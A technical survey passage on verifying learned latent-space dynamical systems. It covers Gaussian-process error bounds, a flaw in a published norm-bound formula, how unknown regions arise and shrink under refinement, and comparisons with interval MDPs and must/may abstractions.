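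The choice of c matters a great deal in the earlier linear example, where x and y are in [−1, 1], the encoder is z = x + y and the next latent value is 1.1x. If c is x, then g̃(z, c) = 1.1c, which is easy to learn. But C is then [−1, 1] for every z, so the predicted set is always [−1.1, 1.1], while the true set for z = 1.5 is only [0.55, 1.1].

A better c records how far x lies along the range of values that z allows. That range runs from max(−1, z − 1) to min(1, z + 1), so

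g̃(z, c) = 1.1 [ (1 − c) max(−1, z − 1) + c min(1, z + 1) ],

with c between 0 and 1. This gives exactly the right set for every z. The price is a crease at z = 0, and every function in the squared exponential kernel's space is smooth. The tight choice therefore breaks an assumption of the error bound, unless the deep kernel's network supplies the crease.

The proof assumes that c is "an accurately learned parameterization". The result is sound only if any two states that share both z and c also share their next latent point, and C contains every value that ψ_c takes on the domain. The second condition is easy to enforce by limiting the network's output.

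The first is harder to guarantee. The states (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) both have z = 0, but their next latent values are 0.55 and −0.55. If ψ_c gives them the same c, the regression treats the difference as noise. With σₙ = 0.1 and no other data, it predicts 0 with σ of about 0.07. For B = 1, the supposed bound then excludes both recorded values.

In theory, c may need as many coordinates as the latent space has. Reed and colleagues use only one in their experiments, which suits the systems they chose. The encoder maps their three-dimensional system to two dimensions, so the states that share a latent point typically form a curve, whose points one number can label. Their six-dimensional system also has only three free coordinates. With four free coordinates, a latent point's next points could fill an area, which one smoothly varying number could not cover.

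### From predictions to arrows

A cell q contains infinitely many latent points, so the analyst has to bound the prediction over all of them at once. Reed and colleagues divide C into pieces and apply the following rule, which Jackson and colleagues had used without the extra coordinate. For each piece v:

1. Find the image of the cell, which is the set of predictions μ(z, c) for all z in q and c in v.
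2. Find the largest error bound over the same z and c, separately for each latent coordinate.
3. Enlarge the candidate target cell q′ by these amounts in every direction.
4. If the image meets the enlarged target, draw an arrow from q to q′.

The analyst omits the arrow only if every piece fails the test. Enlarging the target has the same effect as enlarging the image, since either way, the test is whether some prediction lies within the error bound of q′.

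If we divide the latent values in the linear example into cells of width 0.5, one cell is [1.5, 2]. We ignore the fact that its states leave the square. With the better c and a perfectly accurate mean, the cell's image is [0.55, 1.1]. If the error bound is 0.04, the cell gets two arrows, to [0.5, 1) and [1, 1.5), because the image meets the enlarged versions of those cells. The enlarged version of [0, 0.5) reaches only to 0.54, so it gets no arrow. An error bound of 0.1 adds a third arrow, to [0, 0.5), although no state makes that move. With c equal to x, the image is [−1.1, 1.1] and the cell gets six arrows even when the error bound is tiny.

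Dividing C into pieces matters most when the latent space has several coordinates. Suppose the next points form the diagonal of a unit square. A single box around them covers the whole square, whereas dividing C into ten pieces gives ten small boxes along the diagonal that together cover a tenth of the square.

Computing the exact image of a cell is impractical, so the software computes a set that contains it. It first bounds the output of the deep kernel's network over the cell, then bounds the GP mean over that output. This step takes most of the time needed to build the graph. A loose enclosure only adds arrows, which is safe, but an error bound that is too small may remove an arrow that a real trajectory follows.

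### What the guarantee assumes

Reed and colleagues' correctness theorem gives a "yes" a confidence of at least 1 − δ. The number comes entirely from mapping the regions into the latent space by random sampling. The other premises have no probability attached:

| Premise | If it is false | Status |
|---|---|---|
| g̃ lies in the kernel's function space | No finite B exists | Assumed |
| B is at least the norm of g̃ | The error bound may be too small | Assumed |
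| c accounts for all differences between next points | The predicted set may miss real next points | Assumed |
| The set of states reachable in one step is known | The graph may miss exits from the domain | Assumed |
| The recorded pairs are exact | The error bound may be too small | Assumed |
| The padded hulls contain the mapped regions | Labels may be wrong | Holds with confidence 1 − δ |

The October 2026 version of the paper claims a confidence of at least 99.99%, based on δ = 10⁻⁵, but its appendix gives δ = 10⁻⁴. With δ = 10⁻⁴ and two sampled maps, one for the obstacles and one for the goal, the confidence is 99.98%. This difference matters much less than the five premises that neither figure accounts for.

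The reachable set X̄ consists of the domain X and everything f can reach from it in one step. A larger set is also safe, so X̄ need not be exact. In all their experiments, Reed and colleagues set X̄ to X, which assumes that no state leaves the domain. This is true for the three-dimensional system. Each step rotates the first two coordinates by at most π/7 and shrinks all three by a factor of 0.7, so no coordinate can exceed about 0.94 in absolute value.

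For the robot, the same assumption includes part of what the analyst wants to verify, because leaving the map counts as a failure. A weaker assumption might be enough. The controller sets the robot's velocity and each step lasts 0.4 seconds, so a known speed limit would give a margin around the map that the robot can't cross in one step. The analyst would then have to map the states in that margin too.

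Exact data are easy to obtain in simulation but not from a real range sensor. When σₙ is close to zero, so is the bound near a data point, and even a small measurement error invalidates the bound. Reed and colleagues list noise in the latent space as an open question.

### Does a Lipschitz constant determine B?

Reed and colleagues write that B can be formally bounded and that this requires only a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. They rely on a formula by Jackson and colleagues, whose 2022 preprint bounds the norm by

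B = sup |f(x)| / √(inf κ(x, x′)),

the largest absolute value of the function divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value on the domain. A Lipschitz constant comes in as a way of limiting the largest value.

The formula is wrong. On the interval [−1, 1], the function x³e^(−x²/2)/√6 has its largest value, 0.248, at x = 1. The smallest kernel value is κ(−1, 1) = e⁻², whose square root is 0.368. The formula therefore gives B = 0.67, but the norm is 1. To see why, expand the kernel as

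κ(x, y) = φ₀(x)φ₀(y) + φ₁(x)φ₁(y) + φ₂(x)φ₂(y) + …, with φₙ(x) = xⁿ e^(−x²/2) / √(n!).

The functions φₙ are perpendicular to one another in the kernel's space and each has norm 1. The example is φ₃.

This affects the guarantee even with sensibly placed data. For data points at −1, 0 and 1, the error at x = 0.5 is 0.115, but with B = 0.67 and d* = 0 the theorem would limit it to 0.090. An analyst who trusted that limit could omit a real transition.

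The proof is wrong because it only chooses c so that every matrix M with entries c²κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) has no negative entries. Showing that c bounds the norm requires every such M to be positive semidefinite, meaning that bᵀMb ≥ 0 for every vector b. The 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere has only positive entries but is not positive semidefinite, since b = (1, −1) gives bᵀMb = −2.

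The 2025 journal version keeps the formula and the proof but corrects the accompanying remark on Lipschitz constants. The preprint bounded |f| by the size of the domain plus the Lipschitz constant times the domain's diameter, which fails for a function that sends every state far away. The journal version also requires the function's value at one point.

With the repaired remark, the calculation happens to be safe for φ₃. The function is zero at 0, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.495 on an interval of length 2, and so gets B = 2.7. But the functions

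xⁿ e^(−x²/2) / n

all have Lipschitz constants of at most 1 on [−1, 1] and are zero at 0, so the formula never gives them a B above 5.4. Their norms are √(n!)/n, which is about 190 for n = 10 and 78 million for n = 20. No formula that uses only a Lipschitz constant and one value can bound the norm in this space. The implication runs the other way, as Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, note: a bound on the norm implies a Lipschitz constant.

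Deep kernels can make the error worse. Suppose the network maps the whole domain into an interval of length 0.1, while the function still runs from −1 at one end to 1 at the other. Then all kernel values are above 0.99, and the formula gives a B of about 1.003. The true norm is at least 20, because with this kernel a function of norm B can't change by more than B times the distance.

On a large domain the formula errs in the other direction. For a square of side 4 and a length scale of 1, it gives nearly 3,000 times the function's largest value. A B that large may well exceed the norm of a smooth function, but the analyst has no proof that it does, and the resulting error bounds would be very wide.

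### The reply from universal kernels

Reed and colleagues accept that the squared exponential kernel's space is highly restrictive, but reply that the kernel is universal, meaning that on a bounded, closed domain, some function in its space comes as close as desired to any given continuous function. They therefore treat the verified system as a function in this space that differs from the true system by less than, say, 10⁻¹⁰, and call this a standard assumption.

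The norm of the stand-in matters, and universality does not limit it. The small difference between the stand-in and the true function is harmless, since the analyst could add 10⁻¹⁰ to every error bound to cover it. The data come from the true function, not the stand-in, but with 1,000 pairs and σₙ = 0.01 this shifts the prediction by less than a millionth.

The reply works very well for some functions. The function f(x) = x is not in the space, because the coefficients of its expansion in the φₙ grow instead of shrinking. So, strictly speaking, the assumption fails even for the linear systems that Jackson and colleagues verify. But the first eleven nonzero terms of the expansion match x to within 10⁻¹⁰ on [−1, 1], and their sum has a norm of only about 5.3, so an analyst who used that norm as B would lose almost nothing.

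Approximating the absolute value |x| to within 10⁻¹⁰, by contrast, requires a function with a very large norm. The function has to turn a corner within a tiny interval, so its second derivative must be enormous, and in this kernel's space the second derivative is at most √3 times the norm. The norm must therefore be at least 1.4 billion, and σ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the error bound below 0.1. Neural-network controllers with ReLU activations produce corners of this kind, and the robot's range readings have jumps, which no continuous function can match to within 10⁻¹⁰.

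Reed and colleagues also mention Sobolev spaces, which correspond to rougher Matérn kernels. They argue that g̃ lies in such a space because it is continuous. Here too, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. In one dimension, for example, √|x| is continuous but is not in the Sobolev space of functions with a square-integrable first derivative.

### Working without a known norm

Jackson and colleagues write in the journal version that estimating such constants ad hoc "revokes the correctness of the resulting guarantees". Their formula was meant to solve this problem, which remains unsolved without it.

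Data can show that B is too small. The quantity Yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹Y never exceeds the squared norm of a function that fits exact data, so if it is larger than B², B is too small. For φ₃, the values at −1, 0 and 1 imply only that the norm is at least 0.38. Adding the value at 0.5 raises this bound to 0.94, which rules out B = 0.67. The same test detects the problem with the two states to which ψ_c gave the same c. Their contradictory outputs would require a norm of at least 7.8 with σₙ = 0.1, and more as σₙ shrinks. But passing the test doesn't prove that B is large enough, since the function may vary sharply between the data points.

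A rougher kernel would make the Lipschitz argument valid in one dimension. For κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|) on [−1, 1], a function with absolute value at most M and Lipschitz constant L has a squared norm of at most 2M² + L². For φ₃ this gives B = 0.61, and with the same three data points the error bound at x = 0.5 is 0.41. This bound is valid but three times as wide as the one from the squared exponential kernel with the true norm, and the true error with the rougher kernel is only 0.065. The argument fails in two or more dimensions, because the corresponding Sobolev spaces require more smoothness than a Lipschitz constant guarantees.

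## Where the unknown region comes from and how far it can shrink

A cell can be unknown because it is too large, because the learned model is too uncertain, because the encoder merges states that behave differently, or because the cell's labels are undecided. These causes need different remedies:

| Cause | Smaller cells | More recorded state pairs | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell size | Reduce it | No effect | No effect |
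| Learning error | No effect | Reduce it | Helps if the new dynamics are easier to learn |
| Information lost by the encoder | No effect | No effect | Removes it |
| Undecided labels | Help if the cell straddles a region's border | No effect | Helps if states inside and outside the region share a latent point |

### Cells that are too large

The map x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 3.5 isolates the effect of cell size because its dynamics are known exactly. The goal is the region below 1, and the unsafe region is 7 and above. With cells of width 1, the unknown region was [2, 4).

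At width 0.5, the cell [2, 2.5) moves into [0.5, 1.5) and [2.5, 3) moves into [1.5, 2.5), so both become yes cells. The cell [3.5, 4) moves into [3.5, 4.5), from which no path leads to the goal, so it becomes a no cell. Only [3, 3.5) is still unknown, because its image, [2.5, 3.5), includes the cell itself. At width 0.25, only [3.25, 3.5) is unknown, for the same reason. The length of the unknown region has shrunk from 2 to 0.5 to 0.25, and each further halving of the cells halves it again.

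The unknown region never disappears, though. With N cells, every trajectory from a yes cell reaches the goal within N steps. But a trajectory that starts a distance d below 3.5 needs more than log₂(2.5/d) steps, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. So any finite set of cells leaves some states just below 3.5 unproved, wherever the analyst puts the borders.

### Learning error

Suppose the analyst has only a learned model, which predicts 2x − 3.5 with an error of at most 0.3. With cells of width 0.5, states in [2.5, 3) can now move anywhere in [1.2, 2.8), so that cell gains a self-loop. States in [3.5, 4) can move into [3.2, 4.8), which overlaps [3, 3.5), and from there a path leads to the goal. The unknown region is therefore [2.5, 4), three times as wide as with exact dynamics.

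| Cell width | Unknown with exact dynamics | Unknown with error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 4) | [2, 4) |
| 0.5 | [3, 3.5) | [2.5, 4) |
| 0.25 | [3.25, 3.5) | [2.75, 4) |
| 0.1 | [3.4, 3.5) | [3.1, 3.8) |
| towards 0 | shrinks to nothing | tends to [3.2, 3.8] |

The learning error makes no difference at width 1 but accounts for most of the unknown region at width 0.1. The highest possible next value is 2x − 3.2, which is less than x only if x is below 3.2, so only states below 3.2 are certain to move down. Similarly, only states above 3.8 are certain to move up. The unknown region therefore cannot be narrower than 0.6, twice the error.

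No algorithm could shrink the unknown region below this limit with the same information. The systems 2x − 3.2 and 2x − 3.8 both agree with the prediction to within 0.3, but a trajectory from 3.4 becomes unsafe in the first and reaches the goal in the second, so neither verdict would be sound.

The factor of two comes from the slope of the map. For a slope s greater than 1 and an error e, the same calculation gives a floor of 2e/(s − 1). With a slope of 1.1, an error of 0.3 would leave a region of width 6 unknown, because states near the dividing point move away from it so slowly that a small error can reverse their direction.

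Jackson and colleagues found that both learning error and the grid left cells unknown in a linear system with two variables. With 100 data points, learning error dominated the result. Using 500 and then 2,000 points settled more cells, but with diminishing returns. Some cells were unknown even when the program had the exact equations, purely because of the grid. They write that infinite data would bring the learned result to this baseline, and that further progress would require smaller cells. In another test with 200 data points, they increased the number of cells from 37 to 1,601. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success narrowed, but by less and less.

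With a fixed amount of searching, more data may even loosen the bounds on the prediction over a cell, because the algorithm that computes them adds up one term per data point. A longer time horizon can also enlarge the unknown region, because uncertainties accumulate along the way. In a nonlinear example, Jackson and colleagues found a larger unknown region when they allowed unlimited time to reach the goal than when they allowed one step.

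### What an unknown cell may contain

If the true system is 2x − 3.5, each of the three unknown cells at width 0.5 with error 0.3 has a single outcome. Every state in [2.5, 3) and [3, 3.5) reaches the goal, and every state in [3.5, 4) fails. At width 1, the unknown cell [3, 4) contains some states that reach the goal and some that fail.

An "unknown" verdict doesn't distinguish these cases. If some simulations from a cell satisfy the specification and others violate it, only splitting the cell can give a definite verdict for any part of it.

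### Information lost by the encoder

Now add a hidden coordinate y that never changes and shifts every step:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 3.5 + y(k)
y(k+1) = y(k),

with y between −r and r. If the encoder keeps only x, the next value can lie anywhere within r of 2x − 3.5. The hidden coordinate therefore adds 2r to the floor. For r = 0.1 and a learning error of 0.3, the unknown region tends to [3.1, 3.9], which has width 0.8.

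More state pairs can reduce the 0.6 that comes from learning error, but not the 0.2 that comes from the encoder. The encoder maps the states (3.45, 0.1) and (3.45, 0) to the same value, 3.45, although the first becomes unsafe and the second reaches the goal. Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics would only confirm that both outcomes occur at 3.45.

A better encoder doesn't necessarily need more dimensions. Let z = x + y. Adding the two equations gives

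z(k+1) = 2z(k) − 3.5,

so the latent dynamics are single-valued again. With exact dynamics and cells of width 0.1, only [3.4, 3.5) is unknown. The cost of this encoder is that the goal, x < 1, no longer has a sharp border. Latent points below 0.9 are certainly in the goal, and points from 0.9 to 1.1 may or may not be. This does no harm here because every trajectory in the doubtful band is certainly in the goal one step later.

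The robot's range readings jump, and the regression fills each gap with next points that never occur. Reed and colleagues attribute some of the robot's unknown regions to these filled gaps and report that the borders of those regions correspond to the jumps. They suggest kernels that allow discontinuities, or a separate regression for each region where the dynamics are continuous. Smaller cells wouldn't help, because the model predicts the whole connected set of next points even from a single latent point.

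### Labels that are neither surely true nor surely false

A cell may have neither the "surely inside" nor the "surely outside" label for a region. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) describes models that represent this explicitly by marking each proposition in each state as true, false or unknown.

A cell's label can be undecided for three reasons. If the cell straddles the border of a region, using smaller cells or cutting the cell along the border will fix it. If the cell lies in the padding around a sampled hull, drawing more points from the region makes the padding thinner. These points need only the encoder, so they are much easier to get than state pairs, which require running the system. If the encoder maps states inside and outside the region to the same latent point, only a different encoder helps.

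Undecided labels also affect starting states far from the region itself. Take the original map, and let y be a constant coordinate that has no effect on x. Put an obstacle at x from 1.5 up to 2, but only where y is positive, and let the encoder drop y. A start below 3.5 doubles its distance from 3.5 at each step, so it passes through the doubtful interval if it begins in

[1.5, 2), [2.5, 2.75), [3, 3.125), …

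Each interval is half as wide as the one before, and their widths add up to 1. Under the sound check, a doubtful interval of width 0.5 thus leaves twice that width of starts unknown. (The published labels give them a "no".)

### Why self-loops matter

At width 1, the self-loop on [2, 3) blocked a proof of "eventually reach the goal", because a path could follow it forever.

A self-loop doesn't prevent a proof of "always safe", because it doesn't change whether an unsafe cell is reachable. If the cell is safe, staying there forever is safe too. If a path goes round the loop before reaching an unsafe cell, the same path without the repetitions also reaches it.

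Longer cycles have the same effect as self-loops. With error 0.3 and width 0.5, the cells [3, 3.5) and [3.5, 4) have arrows to each other, so deleting their self-loops would still leave an endless path that alternates between them.

In one dimension, a cell of width w has no self-loop if the model moves every state in it by more than w + e. Smaller cells therefore remove most self-loops, as Jackson and colleagues also observe. A slow system needs especially small cells because its states move little in one step. A cell containing an equilibrium keeps its self-loop at every width because the equilibrium state doesn't move.

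The escape test that Peper and colleagues propose doesn't work for such a loop because, even with exact dynamics, states close to 3.5 take arbitrarily long to leave the cell [3.25, 3.5).

A different proof works, using the fact that the distance from the equilibrium at 3.5 doubles at every step. No trajectory that starts below 3.5 can therefore stay in the cell forever, which rules out the endless path and makes [3.25, 3.5) a yes cell. Splitting alone could never prove this for every state in the cell. However, the proof requires the exact location of the equilibrium, and with a learning error of 0.3, the equilibrium could be anywhere in [3.2, 3.8].

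### Refinement

Reed and colleagues refine the graph by repeating four steps:

1. Find the unknown cells that have an arrow to a yes cell or a no cell.
2. Split each of them in half along every latent dimension.
3. Recompute the arrows and labels that the split affects.
4. Run the model checker again.

In the example with exact dynamics and initial cells of width 1, the first round splits [2, 3) and [3, 4), which leaves only [3, 3.5) unknown. Each later round splits one cell and settles half of it. After ten rounds the graph has 21 cells between −2 and 8, and the unknown region is about 0.001 wide. A uniform grid would need 10,240 cells for the same result.

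The saving is smaller in higher dimensions. In a two-dimensional latent space, a split replaces one cell with four. If the border between success and failure is a smooth curve, about two of the four still touch it, so the number of unknown cells roughly doubles while their total area halves. Ten rounds would multiply the number of unknown cells by about a thousand. In n dimensions, that number grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ⁻¹ per round.

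Bounding the regression's output is again the slow step. Ten rounds took two hours in the robot experiment, and Jackson and colleagues needed 91 hours for a uniform grid of 16,384 cells in two dimensions. Smaller cells don't require more data, though, because a regression gives a prediction at every point.

That advantage disappears when the analyst estimates transition probabilities by counting, because smaller cells mean many more probabilities to estimate. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of probabilities by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately, which requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent. On benchmarks of up to four dimensions, their method used up to 23 times less memory than one without this factoring and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up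 to 25 percentage points.

### Choosing which cells to split

For reach-avoid, the rule used by Reed and colleagues always finds a cell to split while any cell is unknown. This is because an unknown cell has a path to the goal, and that path must at some point step from an unknown cell into a yes cell.

For other formulas, the rule can fail to select any cell even though some are still unknown. Suppose a graph has two safe cells, one labelled A and the other B, each with arrows to itself and the other. For "always safe, visit A, visit B", both cells are unknown, because a path may alternate between them or stay in one forever. Neither has an arrow to a settled cell, so the rule selects nothing. The analyst can avoid this by applying the rule to pairs of a cell and an automaton state, since a pair whose automaton state records both visits is already settled.

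The rule also never splits a "no" cell, so refinement won't correct a cell that is falsely marked "no" because it touches the edge of an enlarged obstacle. The sound check would mark such a cell "unknown" instead, and refinement could then split it.

Other methods choose which cells to split based on the proof being attempted. When a calculation shrinks a set until it stops changing, *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* splits cells just outside the final set, since some of the pieces may then join it. *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2015) distinguishes the cells that the system must reach, where splitting helps to prove progress towards a goal, from the other cells, where splitting helps to prove safety.

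Splitting should never undo a "yes". The analyst can guarantee this by keeping a new arrow only if the old graph had an arrow between the corresponding larger cells, because every path in the new graph then follows a path in the old one. Onderka and Ratschan note that some methods with three truth values lack this property. Those methods also use "must" arrows, and when an analyst splits the target of one, it may no longer be certain that either half is reached, so a proof that relied on the arrow can fail.

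### When refinement ends

Refinement can settle every cell despite learning error. One example is the shrinking system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) with the goal [0, 1), cells of width 0.1 on [0, 4), and an error of 0.1. From a cell that starts at a, the next state is below 0.8a + 0.18, which is less than a for every cell outside the goal. All paths therefore move down from cell to cell until they reach the goal, so every cell is a yes cell.

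If the error is below 0.2, sufficiently small cells leave no starting state unknown. Once the error reaches 0.2, every starting state outside the goal remains unknown, however small the cells, because the true system might be 0.8x + 0.2, whose trajectories approach 1 from above and never enter the goal.

What matters is the margin by which the system meets the requirement. Pick any point in each cell along a path. If the system has Lipschitz constant K and the analyst computes the cells' images exactly, each point differs from the true successor of the previous one by at most

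(K + 1)w + 2e.

Every path is therefore a trajectory of a system with a disturbance of this size at each step. If the requirement holds despite such disturbances, and the regions leave a similar margin for error in the labels, the model checker will prove it. Shrinking the cells removes the first term but not the 2e.

Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proves that for a control system with known equations and any chosen perturbation, however small, there is a finite graph that abstracts the system and that the perturbed system abstracts. An algorithm can therefore find a working controller whenever one exists that tolerates some perturbation. Liu sets aside the question of how large the graph must be. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) extends the result to continuous-time systems.

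Refinement can't settle states that have no margin. In the doubling map with exact dynamics, every state except 3.5 has some margin, so splitting eventually settles each of them, though some remain unsettled at every stage. With learning error, refinement makes no progress below the floor. Almost every cell in [3.2, 3.8] keeps an arrow to a settled cell, so the rule keeps splitting these cells and the graph grows for no benefit.

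A stopping rule is therefore necessary. *Data-Driven Approximate Abstraction for Black-Box Piecewise Affine Systems* stops when the undecided volume falls below a fraction that the user chooses. On the domain [−2, 8), an error of 0.3 leaves at least 6% undecided, so the procedure would never stop if the user chose 5%. A safer rule would also stop when a round of splitting hardly reduces the unknown region.

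### What to do with an unknown verdict

The best next step depends on what causes the unknown region. To find out, the analyst can first rebuild the graph with the error bound set to zero. The resulting verdicts prove nothing, but if most of the unknown region disappears, the cause is learning error. If most of it remains, the analyst can check how widely the predictions from a single latent point spread. A wide spread suggests that the encoder has lost information or that the model is interpolating across a jump. If the spread is narrow and the labels are clear, smaller cells are likely to help.

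New data are most useful where states move slowly. In the doubling map, an error of 0.3 does no harm at x = 2, because a state there moves by 1.5 in one step. Near 3.5, reducing the error to 0.05 would lower the floor from 0.6 to 0.1. For a fixed kernel, the variance of a Gaussian process depends only on where the data points lie, so the analyst can calculate, before taking a new measurement, how much it would reduce the error bound. The measurements may need to be taken outside the unknown cell, since the doubtful arrow can be several steps further along the path.

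Retraining the encoder requires a new graph, but the old "yes" verdicts remain valid because they describe trajectories in the full space. A starting state has a guarantee if either encoder maps it to a "yes" cell, so two encoders that lose different information can together cover more starting states than either alone. If each set of labels is correct with confidence 1 − δ, both sets are correct with confidence at least 1 − 2δ.

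The remaining option is to exclude the unknown starts and operate the system only from yes cells. For reach-avoid, this exclusion need not be permanent, because if a supervised run starts in an unknown cell and reaches a yes cell without having been unsafe, the guarantee applies from then on. With exact dynamics and cells of width 0.5, a trajectory from 3.25 goes to 3.0, which is still in the unknown cell [3, 3.5), and then to 2.5, which is in a yes cell. The operator has to accept the risk of those first two steps, but the guarantee covers the rest of the run.

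## How other verification methods report uncertainty

An unknown cell in Reed and colleagues' graph has some paths that satisfy the specification and some that don't. Other verification methods can return "unknown" because a probability is too close to a threshold to call, a model is unfinished, or a run has not yet gone on long enough. Some methods that start from learned latent models have no unknown verdict and offer a different kind of guarantee.

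### Transitions with probability ranges

A Markov decision process (MDP) gives each transition a probability, which may depend on an action chosen by a controller. An interval MDP gives only a lower and an upper limit for each probability. An imagined player, called nature, picks the actual probabilities within these limits and can pick different ones at every step. Choices that minimize the probability of success give a lower bound on it, and choices that maximize it give an upper bound.

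Take three states, "start", "goal" and "unsafe", with no choice of action. The system never leaves the last two.

| Transition from the start | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| To the unsafe state | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Back to the start | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Let vₖ be the lowest possible probability of reaching the goal within k steps. Then v₀ = 0, and vₖ₊₁ is the smallest value of

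p_goal + p_start · vₖ

that the limits allow. An unhelpful nature chooses 0.5 for the goal and 0.3 for the unsafe state, which leaves 0.2 for another try. The values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.62 and so on, up to 0.625. A helpful nature chooses 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the values rise to 0.875.

Under the threshold rule that Jackson and colleagues use, the verdict depends on the threshold as well as the system. Bounds of 0.625 and 0.875 make the start a "yes" for a threshold of 0.6, "unknown" for 0.8 and a "no" for 0.9.

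A graph with plain arrows is a special case where every arrow has the interval [0, 1] and every missing arrow has [0, 0]. For reach-avoid, both bounds on the probability of success are 1 in a yes cell and 0 in a no cell. In an unknown cell the bounds are 0 and 1, so the cell is unknown for every threshold below 1. Unlike the interval from 0.625 to 0.875, these bounds give no information about how likely success is.

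Jackson and colleagues use Gaussian process regression to compute an interval for each transition probability. If a cell's predicted image misses the target cell by a distance ε, the upper limit is the probability that the regression error exceeds ε. If the image lies inside the target with a margin of ε, the lower limit is the probability that the error stays within ε. If the image is only partly inside, the interval is [0, 1]. In one test, the controller could switch between two linear systems. Using 400 data points for each system, the program found starting states from which the system stays in the domain with probability at least 0.95, whichever actions the controller takes.

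In this setting, the measurements are noisy but the dynamics are deterministic, so the true probability of any move from a given state under a given action is 0 or 1. A computed bound such as 0.9 on that probability reflects confidence in the regression, but the calculation treats the regression error as if it were redrawn at every step.

Suppose a cell has the interval [0.9, 1] for moving to the goal, [0, 0.1] for staying where it is and [0, 0.001] for leaving the domain. The calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999, on the probability of reaching the goal, because a trajectory that stays can still reach it on a later step. But if the regression is wrong about this cell, it is wrong on every visit, and the trajectory may stay there forever. The data support a confidence of only 0.9, which is too low for a "yes" at the threshold 0.95. The analyst can avoid this mistake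 by fixing one confidence level for the whole domain and using the resulting error bound to draw arrows without probabilities. The theorem that Jackson and colleagues start from allows this because it bounds the error at all states at once.

### When a lower limit is zero

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to all of LTL and shows that the guaranteed probability of success can depend heavily on whether the lower limit of an interval is exactly zero. Suppose a state can only return to itself or move to the goal. If the probability of moving to the goal lies in [0, 0.5], nature can choose zero every time, so the guaranteed probability of success is 0. If the interval is [0.01, 0.5], the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever nature chooses.

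A model is called stable if every transition either has a positive lower limit on its probability or is impossible. Nature can't remove a transition from a stable model, so the automata that work for ordinary MDPs still work. Checking a formula on an unstable model becomes a game against nature, which requires an automaton that can run without knowing nature's future choices, such as a deterministic one.

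Writing out this game in full can take a lot of computation. If a state has 11 successors, each with the interval [1/22, 3/22], nature has 2,772 extreme choices at that state. (The intervals from the paper's formula, [1/12, 3/12], would give only 11.) Reach-avoid problems don't require listing these choices. To minimize the probability of success, nature gives each successor its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability up to the upper limits, starting with the successor from which success is least likely.

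### Known probabilities, unknown labels

In Arora and Rao (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, the probabilities are exact but some labels are missing. Their example is a simulator with a module that nobody has checked. Each path then satisfies the formula, violates it or leaves it open. For the requirement "the probability of success is at least θ", the verdict is

- true if paths that satisfy the formula have a total probability of at least θ,
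- false if paths that violate it have a total probability of at least 1 − θ,
- unknown otherwise.

(The second inequality should be strict. If exactly 70% of paths satisfy the formula and 30% violate it, both conditions hold for θ = 0.7.)

Suppose the shares are 70% true, 10% false and 20% open. Once the open paths are resolved, the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so the verdict is true for θ = 0.6, unknown for 0.8 and false for 0.95. A few open paths therefore prevent a definite verdict only when the threshold falls within that range, whereas in a graph without probabilities one bad path is enough to prevent a "yes".

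Arora and Rao need only an ordinary model checker, which they run twice. Before either run, they replace each negated proposition with a new one, much as Reed and colleagues replace ¬p_r with n_r. In the first run, they set every unknown label to false, and if the requirement still holds, the verdict is true. In the second, they set every unknown label to true, and if the requirement still fails, the verdict is false.

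### Transitions that must exist

The arrows in Reed and colleagues' graph mean only that a move may be possible. Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, use two kinds of arrow:

- a may arrow from q to q′ if some state in q can move to some state in q′,
- a must arrow from q to q′ if every state in q can move to some state in q′.

To prove that every run satisfies a requirement, the model checker checks all paths of may arrows. It can refute the requirement with one bad path of must arrows, because each state in the path's first cell has a real run that follows the path. To prove that some run satisfies a requirement, it needs only one suitable path of must arrows, but to refute this it has to check all the may paths. If it can neither prove nor refute the formula, the result is undefined. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues cite a theorem that every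 true or false verdict also holds for the real system.

Suppose, for example, that wind shifts a robot along a line by up to half a unit at each step, and all positions from 2 up are unsafe. With cells of width 1, there is a may arrow from [1, 2) to [2, 3), but no must arrow, because a robot at 1.2 can't get past 1.7 in one step. "Every run stays safe" is therefore undefined for [1, 2). With cells of width 0.5, there are must arrows from [1, 1.5) to [1.5, 2) and from there to [2, 2.5). The wind can therefore blow the robot into the unsafe region from every position in [1, 1.5), so the requirement is false there.

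Checking the negated formula on all paths, which gives a sound "no" for a deterministic system, would not have found this violation. It would have to prove that every run becomes unsafe, which is false because the wind may never blow.

For a deterministic system, must arrows add nothing. Each state has only one successor, so a cell can have a must arrow only if all its states move into the same target cell. The target is then the cell's only successor, and checking the negated formula already covers the path. Reed and colleagues therefore lose no refutations by using only may arrows.

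Must arrows are also needed for requirements about what remains possible. Onderka and Ratschan describe a simplified controller for an aircraft's landing gear. If the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in the wrong state and cannot lower the gear until someone switches it off and on. This violates the requirement that "from every reachable state, it is possible to reach a state with the gear down". No LTL formula expresses this requirement, because LTL describes single runs and the requirement is about what remains possible from each state.

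The same example shows that splitting a cell can destroy a proof that relies on a must arrow. If one cell contains all eight states of the controller, it has a must arrow to itself, which proves that a next state always exists. After a split by the first bit of the state, some states in the lower half stay there and others can only leave. The lower half then has no must arrow, so the model checker can no longer prove even that a next state exists.

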